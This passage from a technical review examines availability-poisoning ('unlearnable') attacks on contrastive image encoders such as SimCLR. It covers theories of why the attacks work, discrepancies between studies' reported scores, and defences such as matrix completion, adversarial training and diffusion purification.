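The most direct evidence for the shortcut account comes from He and colleagues, who studied a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with class-wise Contrastive Poisoning. During training, the alignment loss was far lower on perturbed images than on clean ones. The cosine distance between two views of the same image (1 minus the cosine similarity of their feature vectors) was always close to 0 for perturbed images, but could reach 1 for clean images, which means the two vectors were at right angles. The encoder had learned a way of matching views that often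 failed without the perturbations.

He and colleagues also argue that the noise does not work by revealing the class. Noise made for supervised learners is often linearly separable by class, but they found that their noise against SimCLR was not. That result can apply only to sample-wise noise, since class-wise noise uses one pattern per class and is separable by design. The alignment measurements used class-wise noise, so they describe a different form of the attack.

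Linear separability of the noise poorly predicts whether a poison harms contrastive training. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the noise from several attacks. The classifiers reached 99.3% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and 100% on Transferable Unlearnable Examples, but SimCLR scored 89.5% under the first attack and 56.3% under the second.

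### Alignment and uniformity gaps

Wang and colleagues turned the comparison of clean and perturbed images into two numbers. Let D be the clean dataset and D′ its poisoned version. An encoder trained on D′ processes both, and the gaps are

$$\mathcal{AG} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(D) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(D')$$

$$\mathcal{UG} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(D) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}(D')$$

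A large alignment gap means that the encoder places two views of a clean image much further apart than two views of a perturbed one. A large uniformity gap means that clean images crowd together while perturbed ones spread out. Eight of the sixteen attacks on SimCLR illustrate the range:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic linearly separable | 0.08 | 0.00 | 90.6 |
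| Error-minimising | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0 |
| Targeted adversarial | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| Untargeted adversarial | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |
| Self-ensemble | 0.24 | 0.25 | 37.3 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 0.30 | 0.76 | 48.1 |
| Contrastive Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.87 | 38.7 |
| Transferable Poisoning (earlier version) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 31.4 |

Contrastive Poisoning's alignment gap of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of about 0.28 in average similarity. Its uniformity gap shows that different clean images also end up too close together, which the alignment measurements do not capture.

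Across all sixteen attacks, SimCLR's accuracy has a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between two groups of attacks. Ten weak attacks have small gaps and leave accuracy above 86%, while six strong ones have larger gaps and reduce it below 49%. Among the weak attacks, the correlation is only −0.18 with the alignment gap and −0.36 with the uniformity gap. Among the strong ones, the figures are −0.61 and −0.17. The gaps therefore distinguish strong attacks from weak ones well but are much less reliable for ranking the strong ones. Self-ensemble protection, for example, has the smallest uniformity gap of the six strong attacks but the second-lowest accuracy.

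A correlation across attacks also can't show that the gaps cause the damage, because the gaps and the accuracy both result from the same training run, and the attacks differ in many other ways. A better comparison varies one setting of one attack. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the augmentations used to make error-minimising noise, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27 and the uniformity gap from 0.07 to 0.34, while SimCLR's accuracy fell at every step. The resulting noise also gave SimCLR a much lower contrastive loss during training than ordinary error-minimising noise did, as the shortcut account predicts.

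A large gap also does not show that the encoder has lost the information it needs. Adversarial poisons have larger gaps than the weak attacks, but a clean probe recovers much of the lost accuracy.

### Links between supervised and contrastive losses

Augmented unlearnable examples (AUE) use only a supervised loss yet harm contrastive encoders. To explain why, Wang and colleagues prove a bound for a toy model. Its encoder outputs unit-length feature vectors, and a linear classifier with an invertible square matrix W turns them into scores for n equally common classes. The supervised loss is the mean squared error between the scores and a target that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The contrastive loss uses a single negative and a temperature of 1.

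If the average supervised error E is small, most views have scores close to their targets. Two views of one image share a target, so their scores are similar, and because W is invertible, their features must be similar too. Views from different classes have scores about √2 apart, so their features must also be some distance apart. Let σ₁ and σₙ be the most and the least that W can stretch a vector. For small E and a negative from another class, the argument gives, with probability at least 1 − 4√E,

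$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} < \log\left(1+\exp\left(\frac{2n\sqrt{E}}{\sigma_n^2}-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{2n\sqrt{E}}\big)^2}{\sigma_1^2}\right)\right)$$

This differs from the published bound, whose proof drops the exponentials in its last step and has σₙ where σₙ² should be. The published bound can't be correct because, with ten classes, no supervised error and W equal to the identity matrix, it limits the contrastive loss to at most 0.07, but a loss of this form can't fall below log(1 + e⁻²), about 0.13. The corrected bound gives 0.31 in this case and still increases with E, so the qualitative conclusion still holds.

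Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their inequality is loose, and the corrected one is too. An encoder that can't tell the partner from the negative has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. With ten classes and the identity matrix, the corrected limit is below 0.69 only if E is below about 0.00016, whereas giving every class a score of 0.1 produces an error of 0.09. The model must also have exactly as many features as classes, while a ResNet-18 has 512. The bound is best read as an illustration of why the two losses can fall together.

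A more general result comes from Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They compare a standard contrastive loss with one that uses labels only to leave out negatives from the view's own class. With C classes of equal size and a temperature of 1, the first loss is never lower than the second and exceeds it by at most

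$$\log\left(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

This limit is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.07 for 100, and it holds for any encoder.

Practical methods use lower temperatures, for which e^(2/τ) replaces e² in the same argument. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.5, the limit becomes 1.96 for ten classes and 0.44 for 100. The total reduction in the earlier batch example, from 6.93 to 4.94, was 1.99, so the theorem provides almost no information about CIFAR-10 at this temperature.

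The theorem holds for any labelling with classes of equal size, including a random one. It therefore applies equally to an encoder that responds only to noise, so it can't show that an encoder has learned real classes. It also doesn't imply that a single poison works against both contrastive and supervised training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Contrastive Poisoning generated with SimCLR barely affected supervised training, even on CIFAR-100, where the theorem's limit is lower.

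Two similar losses could still lead training in different directions. In *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025) trained supervised and self-supervised contrastive models with the same starting weights, batches and augmentations. The models' features stayed similar even as their weights drifted apart, and were more similar with more classes or a higher temperature. Features trained with cross-entropy, the supervised loss used for AUE, matched the self-supervised features less closely. These experiments used ordinary image datasets, so they don't show how supervised and self-supervised training compare on poisoned data.

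### The mutual-information account

Zhu and colleagues propose that unlearnable examples work by reducing the mutual information between an encoder's features for clean images and for their perturbed versions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to estimate for long vectors, so they projected the features onto many random lines, estimated the mutual information along each, and averaged the results.

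For supervised ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10, the mutual information estimate was 0.712 with clean training, 0.675 with random noise, and between 0.497 and 0.640 with the nine poisons tested. The drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy.

Their own results under adversarial training, a defence that trains on deliberately perturbed inputs, raise a problem for this account, because similar drops in mutual information came with very different drops in accuracy. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by 0.072 in ordinary training and by 0.073 in adversarial training, but accuracy fell by 70.3 points in ordinary training and by 0.5 points in adversarial training.

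The theoretical link to accuracy is an upper limit on the clean risk:

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(Z,Z')$$

Here R is the expected error on each kind of data, Z and Z′ are the clean and poisoned features, I is their mutual information, H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, and d measures how far apart the two feature distributions are. The proof assumes that the clean features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning adds a Gaussian shift. Lower mutual information raises the limit on clean error but doesn't necessarily raise the error itself.

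In a second theorem, which assumes an approximately Gaussian model, the limit on mutual information falls as the spread of poisoned features within each class shrinks. Zhu and colleagues use this result to design an attack called Mutual Information Unlearnable Examples. They optimise noise to pull the features of perturbed images from the same class together and push different classes apart. They treat another term in the limit as constant, although changing the noise could change that term too. The attack reduced supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9.95%.

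A-MI-UE, the version of the attack for contrastive victims, adds stronger augmentations. It left SimCLR at 52.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 91.71% without poisoning and 56.32% under Transferable Unlearnable Examples. This is only a modest improvement over Transferable Unlearnable Examples, and it covers a single contrastive method. AUE, which adds strong augmentations to plain error-minimising noise, left SimCLR at 52.4% in tests by Wang and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the similar scores suggest that the augmentations may account for most of A-MI-UE's effect on SimCLR. Running the attack against SimCLR with and without the augmentations would test this.

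### Does training have to find the shortcut?

None of these theorems proves that a victim's encoder must end up relying on the shortcut. Robinson and colleagues prove that an encoder can minimise InfoNCE whether it ignores the picture's content or preserves it. Which kind of encoder training produces depends on the network, the optimiser and the settings. A proof would have to follow training from its random starting weights and show that the encoder learns the noise first, after which learning the picture reduces the loss too little for the encoder to learn it properly.

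Experiments suggest that training often favours the easier feature, though the victim's settings can change the outcome. In the tests with colour, shape and texture, even a randomly initialised encoder gave good accuracy on colour. Robinson and colleagues found that encoders trained at a high temperature represented colour well and shape and texture poorly, while a low temperature had the opposite effect. In Chen, Luo and Li's random-bit experiments, however, a lower temperature helped only slightly and reduced accuracy when there were no added bits.

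The training curves on poisoned images are also consistent with the encoder learning a shortcut early. When Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on AUE, clean test accuracy fell sharply after the first few epochs and then rose slowly. Over the same period, the uniformity gap shrank while the alignment gap stayed fairly stable. The encoder may have learned the noise first and then gradually learned some of the image content, but these curves don't establish that order. A more direct test would be to swap the perturbations between images after training. If an image's features changed to resemble those of the image its new perturbation came from, that would show that the encoder relies on the noise.

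## Comparisons across studies: why the same attack gets different scores

Four studies tested overlapping sets of attacks on small images with a ResNet-18. Some of their scores for the same attack differ by more than 30 points, while others agree almost exactly. The table gives accuracy on clean test images:

| Attack | Dataset and victim | He and colleagues (%) | Wang and colleagues (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) | Huang, Styborski and colleagues (%) |
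|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 81.5 | 48.4 (targeted) | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | – | 25.6 (targeted) | 26.2 | – |
| Contrastive Poisoning | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 44.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 73.1 |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with BYOL | CIFAR-10, supervised | – | 11.0 | 93.7 | – |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with BYOL | CIFAR-100, supervised | – | 74.7 | 73.7 | – |
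| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | – | 16.9 | 55.4 | – |
| AUE | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | – | 52.4 | 59.0 | – |
| AUE | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | – | 13.6 | 61.1 | – |
| Targeted AAP | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | – | 39.1 | 42.9 | – |
| Targeted AAP | CIFAR-100, SimCLR | – | 20.1 | 18.3 | – |

The clean SimCLR baselines are within 1.3 points of each other on CIFAR-10 and within half a point on CIFAR-100, so no study has an unusually good or bad victim model. Some rows agree, so the differences in the others cannot come from a cause that would affect every attack.

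### The two probes compared directly

The best-documented difference between the studies is whether they train the linear probe on clean or poisoned data. Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on SimCLR encoders trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples were about equally effective under both. With adversarial poisoning, self-ensemble protection, AUE and AAP, the clean probe recovered much of the lost accuracy.

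The results divide according to the loss used to make the noise. The first two attacks use a contrastive loss, while the other four use only a supervised one. Strong augmentation evidently helps the noise from AUE and AAP reach the encoder's features, but these two attacks still damage the features for clean images less than the contrastive attacks do.

The two probes can give opposite results on the same encoder. Suppose, as a toy example, that the encoder outputs a single number, +1 for clean cats and −1 for clean dogs. An adversarial poison adds dog features to cats and cat features to dogs, shifting each by 3, so perturbed cats land at −2 and perturbed dogs at +2. A probe trained on the poisoned images learns that negative numbers mean "cat" and gets every clean image wrong, while one trained on clean images gets them all right. If the encoder responded only to the noise, clean cats and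 dogs would both land at 0, and neither probe could separate them.

A low score under a poisoned probe can therefore come from a damaged encoder or from a linear layer that fit the poison's perturbations. Only a clean probe isolates the damage to the encoder. The poisoned probe is still the right test when a scraper has only protected images.

The clean probe that He and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 favors the victim because it trains on unperturbed copies of the same 50,000 images. A victim who had those copies would not need the perturbed ones. Their tests on other datasets are more realistic. Compared with an encoder trained on clean CIFAR-10, sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning lowered probe accuracy from 78.2% to 43.1% on STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, and from 47.2% to 16.7% on CIFAR-100.

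A scraper might not need many clean labels to benefit from a clean probe, because a linear layer for ten classes on ResNet-18's 512 features has only 5,130 parameters. It would be useful to know how quickly accuracy recovers as the number of clean labelled images grows, especially for AUE and AAP.

### Adversarial poisoning

The choice of probe can't fully explain the gap between the 81.5% that He and colleagues measured with a clean probe and the 48.4% that Wang and colleagues measured with a poisoned one. Liu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, assume that the victim has only poisoned data, but they measured 75.3%, which is 27 points higher.

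Differences in victim training are also unlikely to explain the different scores. All three studies train SimCLR for 1,000 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.5, then fit the linear layer for 100 epochs. Liu and colleagues' scores for adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-100 are within a point of Wang and colleagues', and the two studies' scores for targeted AAP differ by less than four points on both datasets.

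The most likely remaining cause is that the two studies used different adversarial noise on CIFAR-10. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the scores from Liu and colleagues being 22 to 27 points higher for all four contrastive methods. The noise could differ in the wrong class each image is pushed towards, or in how the attacker trained the frozen classifier. Supervised tests would not have revealed the difference, because both versions kept supervised accuracy below 10%. The low figure does seem repeatable within one set-up, since SimCLR scored 52.3% when Wang and colleagues ran their own AAP generator with the strong augmentations turned off.

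Small differences in the victim's augmentations might also explain why scores differ. In the defence tests by Liu and colleagues, adding Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, lowered accuracy under adversarial poisoning from 76.7% to 57.5%. In the equivalent test by Wang and colleagues, it changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. If one extra augmentation can change accuracy by 19 points, an unreported detail of the augmentation code might also change it considerably.

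That defence table probably contains an error. Its caption gives SimCLR as the victim, but the undefended scores for all five poisons match the BYOL scores in the main results. This hardly matters for adversarial poisoning, because the two victims' scores are about a point apart. For Transferable Unlearnable Examples, the undefended accuracy could be 47.5% or 88.3%, depending on which victim was used.

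### Contrastive Poisoning

Three of the four SimCLR scores for Contrastive Poisoning lie between 38.7% and 44.9%, but Huang, Styborski and colleagues report 73.1%. The choice of probe probably doesn't explain the gap, since it makes little difference for this attack. They trained their victim models for 400 epochs instead of 1,000, but this lowered clean accuracy by only about a point. In the training curves of Wang and colleagues, SimCLR's accuracy on poisoned data rose slowly during later training, so stopping earlier should have lowered the score, if it had any effect.

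Weaker noise is a more plausible cause. Huang, Styborski and colleagues say they kept the default settings, but they don't name the contrastive method used to make the noise. In tests by He and colleagues, noise made with a different contrastive method raised SimCLR's accuracy to 65.1% at most. Their closest result to the 73.1% outlier is 71.6%, for BYOL noise made with gradients through only one of the two encoders. A mismatched method and incomplete gradients together would be roughly enough to explain the outlier, but there is no direct evidence of either.

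The outlier makes a competing attack look stronger. Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, the filtering attack by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, lowers SimCLR's accuracy to 43.2%. This is 30 points below their own score for Contrastive Poisoning, but less than 2 points below the score from He and colleagues and above the other two scores. Its advantage against supervised training is much more certain, because sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning usually has little effect there.

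The exception is the noise that Wang and colleagues made with BYOL, which held supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.0%. Liu and colleagues also made noise with BYOL, but theirs left accuracy at 93.7%. The two studies agree on CIFAR-100, so they most likely differ on CIFAR-10 because Wang and colleagues used class-wise noise there.

The contrastive victims' scores can't confirm this. The BYOL noise used by Liu and colleagues left MoCo at 38.4%, close to the 32.7% in the other study, even though the supervised accuracies differ greatly. The question matters because Wang and colleagues report a worst-case accuracy of 41.8% for this noise, the best result for any earlier attack in their CIFAR-10 comparison. Going by the supervised score from Liu and colleagues, the noise would be nearly useless against a scraper who has labels.

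### AUE on CIFAR-100

For contrastive victims, the studies disagree most about AUE. Wang and colleagues found that it reduced SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 63.9% to 13.6%. Liu and colleagues found a drop of only 2.4 points, from 63.5% to 61.1%, and similarly small effects on MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam. Both studies used a poisoned probe, and their results for AAP on the same dataset agree, so the difference probably comes from the AUE noise.

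Liu and colleagues' other results suggest that the noise was generated with too little augmentation. In their study, AUE harmed SimCLR less than plain error-minimising noise, which left accuracy at 55.3%. AUE also harmed supervised training more than in the original study, reducing accuracy to 3.4% instead of 6.9%. Weaker augmentation would produce both differences, which also appear on Tiny-ImageNet and Mini-ImageNet.

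Liu and colleagues may have mistakenly used 0.6, the augmentation strength recommended for CIFAR-10, on datasets where Wang and colleagues used 1.0. That alone may not make AUE weaker than noise generated without strong augmentation. They are less likely to have used a different version of the attack, because they cite the February 2024 preprint that contains the original scores. Regenerating the noise at several augmentation strengths and testing it on one victim model would settle much of the question.

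The CIFAR-100 scores for Transferable Unlearnable Examples have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues report 55.4% accuracy for SimCLR, while Wang and colleagues report 16.9% and Ren and colleagues, who designed the attack, report 19.5%. All three studies found supervised accuracy of about 1%, so here too the noise worked against supervised training in every study but largely failed against contrastive training in Liu and colleagues' study.

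These weak baselines exaggerate the lead of Transferable Poisoning, the attack by Liu and colleagues, but it would still lead with stronger ones. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 16.5%, compared with 21.4% for AAP, the best competing attack in their tests. If AUE had performed as it did for Wang and colleagues, its worst case would have been 19.2%, and the lead would have shrunk from 4.9 points to 2.7.

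### Paper versions and candidate victims

The first version of Transferable Poisoning also has two very different scores on CIFAR-10. In October 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that the best victim reached only 32.6% accuracy. Wang and colleagues later measured a worst case of 61.8%.

The choice of victim algorithms can explain most of this gap. The 2023 study covered supervised learning, supervised contrastive learning, a semi-supervised method, SimCLR and SimSiam. Wang and colleagues measured 31.4% for SimCLR and 30.7% for SimSiam, both consistent with the original claim. Their high worst case came from BYOL, and MoCo was also high at 54.1%. The attack may have worked equally well in both studies, with the second including victims against which it was less effective.

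### Datasets that share a name

The larger-image benchmarks are less standardised than CIFAR. For Mini-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues use images of 84 by 84 pixels and 50,000 training images. Liu and colleagues crop the images to 64 by 64 and make their own random split, with 48,000 for training and the rest for testing. The resulting SimCLR scores put the attacks in a different order:

| Poison on Mini-ImageNet | Wang and colleagues (%) | Liu and colleagues (%) |
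|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 68.0 |
| Targeted adversarial | 48.9 | 46.9 |
| AUE | 15.0 | 54.2 |
| Targeted AAP | 43.8 | 27.2 |

AUE is by far the strongest of the three attacks in one study and the weakest in the other. Image size is unlikely to be the main reason, because AUE was also weaker in Liu and colleagues' study on Tiny-ImageNet (26.8% against 10.8%), where both studies use 64-by-64 images. The network may contribute to the difference in clean accuracy. On these datasets, Wang and colleagues use an unmodified ResNet-18, whose first layers shrink each side of the image fourfold. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they changed those layers, as researchers commonly do for small images.

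ImageNet-100 also varies between studies. He and colleagues chose 100 classes at random, as did Wang and colleagues, while Huang, Styborski and colleagues took the first 100. Clean SimCLR accuracy is 69.3% in He's study, 61.8% in Wang's and 71.0% in Huang and Styborski's. Wang and colleagues apparently used batches of 512 images instead of 128, which means fewer weight updates over the same 200 epochs.

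Some baselines in the ImageNet-100 table from Huang, Styborski and colleagues aren't comparable with the others, because their Contrastive Poisoning, adversarial and error-minimising datasets contain only a fifth of the images. Under Contrastive Poisoning, SimCLR scored 18.8%, compared with the 48.2% that He and colleagues found with the full dataset. Supervised training scored 57.5%, compared with 77.7% on the full clean set. On CIFAR-10, their Contrastive Poisoning noise lowered supervised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so most of the 20-point drop probably comes from having fewer images. Training SimCLR on the same fifth of the images without noise would show how much of its drop has the same cause.

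They also strengthened two other baselines for ImageNet-100 because the original settings had too little effect. They set the budget for synthetic linearly separable noise to 16/255, twice the usual limit, and changed five pixels in the one-pixel attack.

Their comparison leaves out AUE, AAP, Transferable Unlearnable Examples and Transferable Poisoning, the closest competitors to an attack meant to work against both supervised and contrastive learning. In separate ImageNet-100 experiments, AUE left SimCLR at 5.2% accuracy and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning left it at 9.3%. These results can't replace the missing comparison because the classes and batch sizes differ, the probes may differ, and only AUE keeps its perturbations within 8/255.

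### Independent benchmarks

Most of the disputed scores come from researchers testing other people's attacks as baselines for their own. They have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, but attacks don't always do best in their inventors' tests. Contrastive Poisoning worked better against SimCLR in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues than in tests by its inventors.

A benchmark run by a group without a competing attack would be more reliable. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, August 2023), a benchmark of availability attacks and defences, lists Contrastive Poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples as attacks on unsupervised learning, separately from supervised ones. But it predates Transferable Poisoning, AUE, AAP and Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, so it can't resolve the disagreements about them. A newer benchmark could do so by training every victim on the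 same published noise files and reporting both a clean and a poisoned probe.

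## Defence experiments: augmentation, matrix completion, adversarial training and purification

In most of the results so far, the victim trains on the perturbed images as they are, but a victim who suspects poisoning can process the images first or change the training procedure. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) groups such defences into preprocessing, robust training and purification with generative models. Researchers developed most of them for supervised learners, but He and colleagues proposed matrix completion to counter their own attack on contrastive learning.

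### How matrix completion works

He and colleagues use matrix completion as an augmentation. They drop each pixel of an image with a probability of 0.25, then estimate the missing pixels from the remaining ones using the method Chatterjee introduced in *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding* (2012).

The method treats a colour channel as a matrix Y and splits it into a sum of simple patterns, a step called singular value decomposition:

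$$Y = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern multiplies a vertical profile u_i by a horizontal profile v_i, and the singular value s_i measures its strength. The number of patterns with nonzero strength is the matrix's rank. Plain stripes have rank 1, while an irregular texture needs many patterns. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rescale the pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and set the dropped pixels to 0.
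2. Decompose the matrix and discard the weaker patterns.
3. Divide the remaining sum by the share of pixels kept, 0.75, to make up for the zeros.
4. Clip any value outside the range and return to the original scale.

Take a 4-by-4 patch with a uniform value of 0.8, and suppose the attacker adds a chessboard pattern of ±0.06. This is just within the usual budget, since 8/255 becomes 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dropping the diagonal removes exactly a quarter of the pixels:

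$$Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.74 & 0.86 & 0.74\\ 0.74 & 0 & 0.74 & 0.86\\ 0.86 & 0.74 & 0 & 0.74\\ 0.74 & 0.86 & 0.74 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 2.34, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.62. The largest corresponds to a uniform pattern, because every row adds up to 2.34. The smallest corresponds to the chessboard, and the other two come from the missing diagonal. Keeping only the largest sets every pixel to 2.34/4, or 0.585, which removes the chessboard. Dividing by 0.75 then raises each pixel to 0.78, which is nearly the right brightness.

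Keeping half the singular values gives a rougher result. Two patterns tie for the second-largest singular value, and including either one shifts four pixels by 0.57. Two of those pixels fall to 0.21, and the other two rise above 1, so the program clips them. The chessboard is still gone, but the reconstruction contains errors more than nine times the size of the poison.

A CIFAR-10 channel has 32 by 32 pixels, so the mask removes about 256 of 1,024. The matrix has 32 singular values. He and colleagues clip 50% of them, which presumably means discarding the weaker 16. Chatterjee's own rule instead keeps a pattern only if

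$$s_i \ge (2+\eta)\sqrt{n\hat{p}}$$

where n is the longer side of the matrix, p̂ is the share of pixels kept and η is a small positive number such as 0.01. For this channel, the threshold is 2.01 × √(32 × 0.75), or 9.85. No perturbation within the budget could reach it alone, because its largest singular value is at most 32 × 0.063, or 2.0. But much of the picture would disappear too. A uniform channel with value c has a singular value of about 24|c| after masking, so the rule would turn any uniform channel between −0.41 and 0.41 into mid-grey. Keeping a fixed half preserves far more detail. Chatterjee also warned against using the published algorithm without adjustments.

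### The low-rank argument

The idea of dropping and reconstructing pixels comes from *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which defends trained classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs perturbed at test time. Yang and colleagues argue that a few patterns describe a photograph's global structure well, while crafted noise depends on a precise local arrangement of pixels. Randomly dropping pixels breaks up that arrangement, and reconstruction then recovers the global structure.

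They tested the first part of this argument by counting how many singular values are needed to capture 90% of an image's energy. The count was below 5 for about 90% of CIFAR-10 images and below 10 for about 90% of Tiny-ImageNet images, which are 64 pixels wide. In ordinary supervised learning, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 rose from 93.4% to 94.8% with singular value thresholding, and two slower reconstruction methods did almost as well.

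The theory gives weaker support for using the method against poison. Chatterjee's theorem covers noise that is independent across pixels and has zero mean. A poison is fixed in advance, so the theorem's guarantee applies to recovering the poisoned image. The guarantee is also loose for small images. For a matrix of rank r with m rows, the bound on the mean squared error is roughly a constant times √(r/(mp)), where p is the probability of keeping a pixel. With rank 5 and 32 rows, the bound is 0.46 times an unspecified constant, while filling the whole channel with mid-grey gives an error of at most 1.

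A low-rank pattern can still be added noise. The synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues consists of 8-by-8 patches, so each of its channels has a rank of at most 4. Low-rank reconstruction might leave much of it in place.

### Results against Contrastive Poisoning

He and colleagues tested the defences on CIFAR-10 with a SimCLR victim and a clean probe:

| Defence | Sample-wise noise (%) | Class-wise noise (%) |
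|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 64/255 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Gaussian blur, 15 by 15 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Cutout, one 16-by-16 hole | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Training on clean data gives 91.8% accuracy. Matrix completion beats the next-best defence against sample-wise noise by 6.3 points, and on class-wise noise it comes within 3.6 points of clean accuracy. It needs no labels, clean images or pretrained model.

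Weak random noise works slightly better than matrix completion against class-wise poisoning, restoring accuracy to within 1.5 points of the clean score. Against sample-wise poisoning, the noise recovers only 9.2 of the 46.9 lost points. A victim who doesn't know which type of poisoning the attacker used would do better with matrix completion.

Stronger processing can damage the images as well as the poison. Under class-wise noise, the large blur lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 6.9 points compared with no defence. Strong random noise gives 73.6% accuracy for both forms of poison, which suggests that the added noise has become the main limit. The table doesn't include results for clean images put through each defence, so the remaining effect of the poison can't be separated from the damage done by the defence.

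The low-rank step may not be the main reason that matrix completion works. In a large square matrix of independent noise, the weaker half of the singular values holds only about 11% of the energy, so discarding it removes little of the noise. The mask also adds a lot of noise. For a pixel value of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, dropping and rescaling produces an error with a standard deviation of 0.29, or 37 on the scale of 0 to 255. If the two views of an image get different masks, this noise could make the poison hard to match between them. Training with dropped pixels but no low-rank reconstruction would show how much the reconstruction contributes.

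### Adversarial contrastive training

Adversarial training looks for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the model to withstand it. A simple contrastive version is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\; T_1(x),\; T_2(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

where T₁ and T₂ are random augmentations. At each step, the victim perturbs a view to make it hard to match with its partner, then updates the encoder to match them anyway. The clean image lies within 8/255 of the poisoned one. An encoder whose features barely change over that distance must therefore treat the two images alike, and whatever it learns from the poisoned images carries over to clean ones.

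He and colleagues use AdvCL, a version by Fan and colleagues that adds the high-frequency part of each image and automatically generated labels. Wang and colleagues also report results for "AdvCL" but cite an earlier method by Kim and colleagues, so the two studies may have used different procedures.

With adversarial training, SimCLR's accuracy is between 77.5% and 82.3% under seven poisons, compared with 32.3% to 68.9% without a defence. The narrow range suggests that adversarial training itself limits accuracy, as He and colleagues argue. Supervised results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this, since standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 93.4% to 79.4%.

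### Compression, selected augmentations and diffusion

Several other defences came from work on supervised poisons. Image Shortcut Squeezing uses greyscale conversion and JPEG compression. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds each wave's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. A perturbation of at most 8 levels per pixel changes each wave's strength by at most 64. At quality 10, a common setting for this defence, a standard encoder uses steps of up to 255 for the finest waves, so fine noise mostly rounds away. Broad patterns survive better because the steps for broader waves are smaller.

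UEraser applies several random augmentations to each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. An image whose poison still works has a low loss, so the highest-loss version is more likely to be one in which the augmentation has disrupted the poison.

AVATAR purifies the images with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The victim first mixes the poisoned image x′ with Gaussian noise z,

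$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;x' + \sqrt{\beta}\;z$$

and then runs the diffusion model to remove all the noise. If β is 0.01, for example, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, already more than the poison's maximum of 0.063. More noise hides the poison better but also destroys detail that the model then has to invent.

AVATAR makes a strong assumption about the victim's access to clean data. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) notes that the defence's diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained on the 50,000 unprotected images. A scraper who had those images wouldn't need the poisoned ones. A diffusion model trained on other photographs would make a fairer test.

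### AUE and AAP under defences

Wang and colleagues tested their two attacks, along with targeted adversarial poisoning and Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE) made with SimCLR. The supervised victims reach 95.5% on clean CIFAR-10:

| Attack, supervised victim | No defence (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) | UEraser (%) | UEraser-Max (%) | AVATAR (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
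| AUE | 18.9 | 18.2 | 84.9 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Targeted AAP | 9.2 | 9.1 | 84.3 | 64.7 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 81.6 |
| Untargeted AAP | 29.7 | 23.8 | 84.0 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 86.6 | 79.6 |
| Targeted adversarial | 9.5 | 11.4 | 84.6 | 68.0 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 81.0 |
| TUE | 10.6 | 28.0 | 82.1 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 83.2 | 81.7 |

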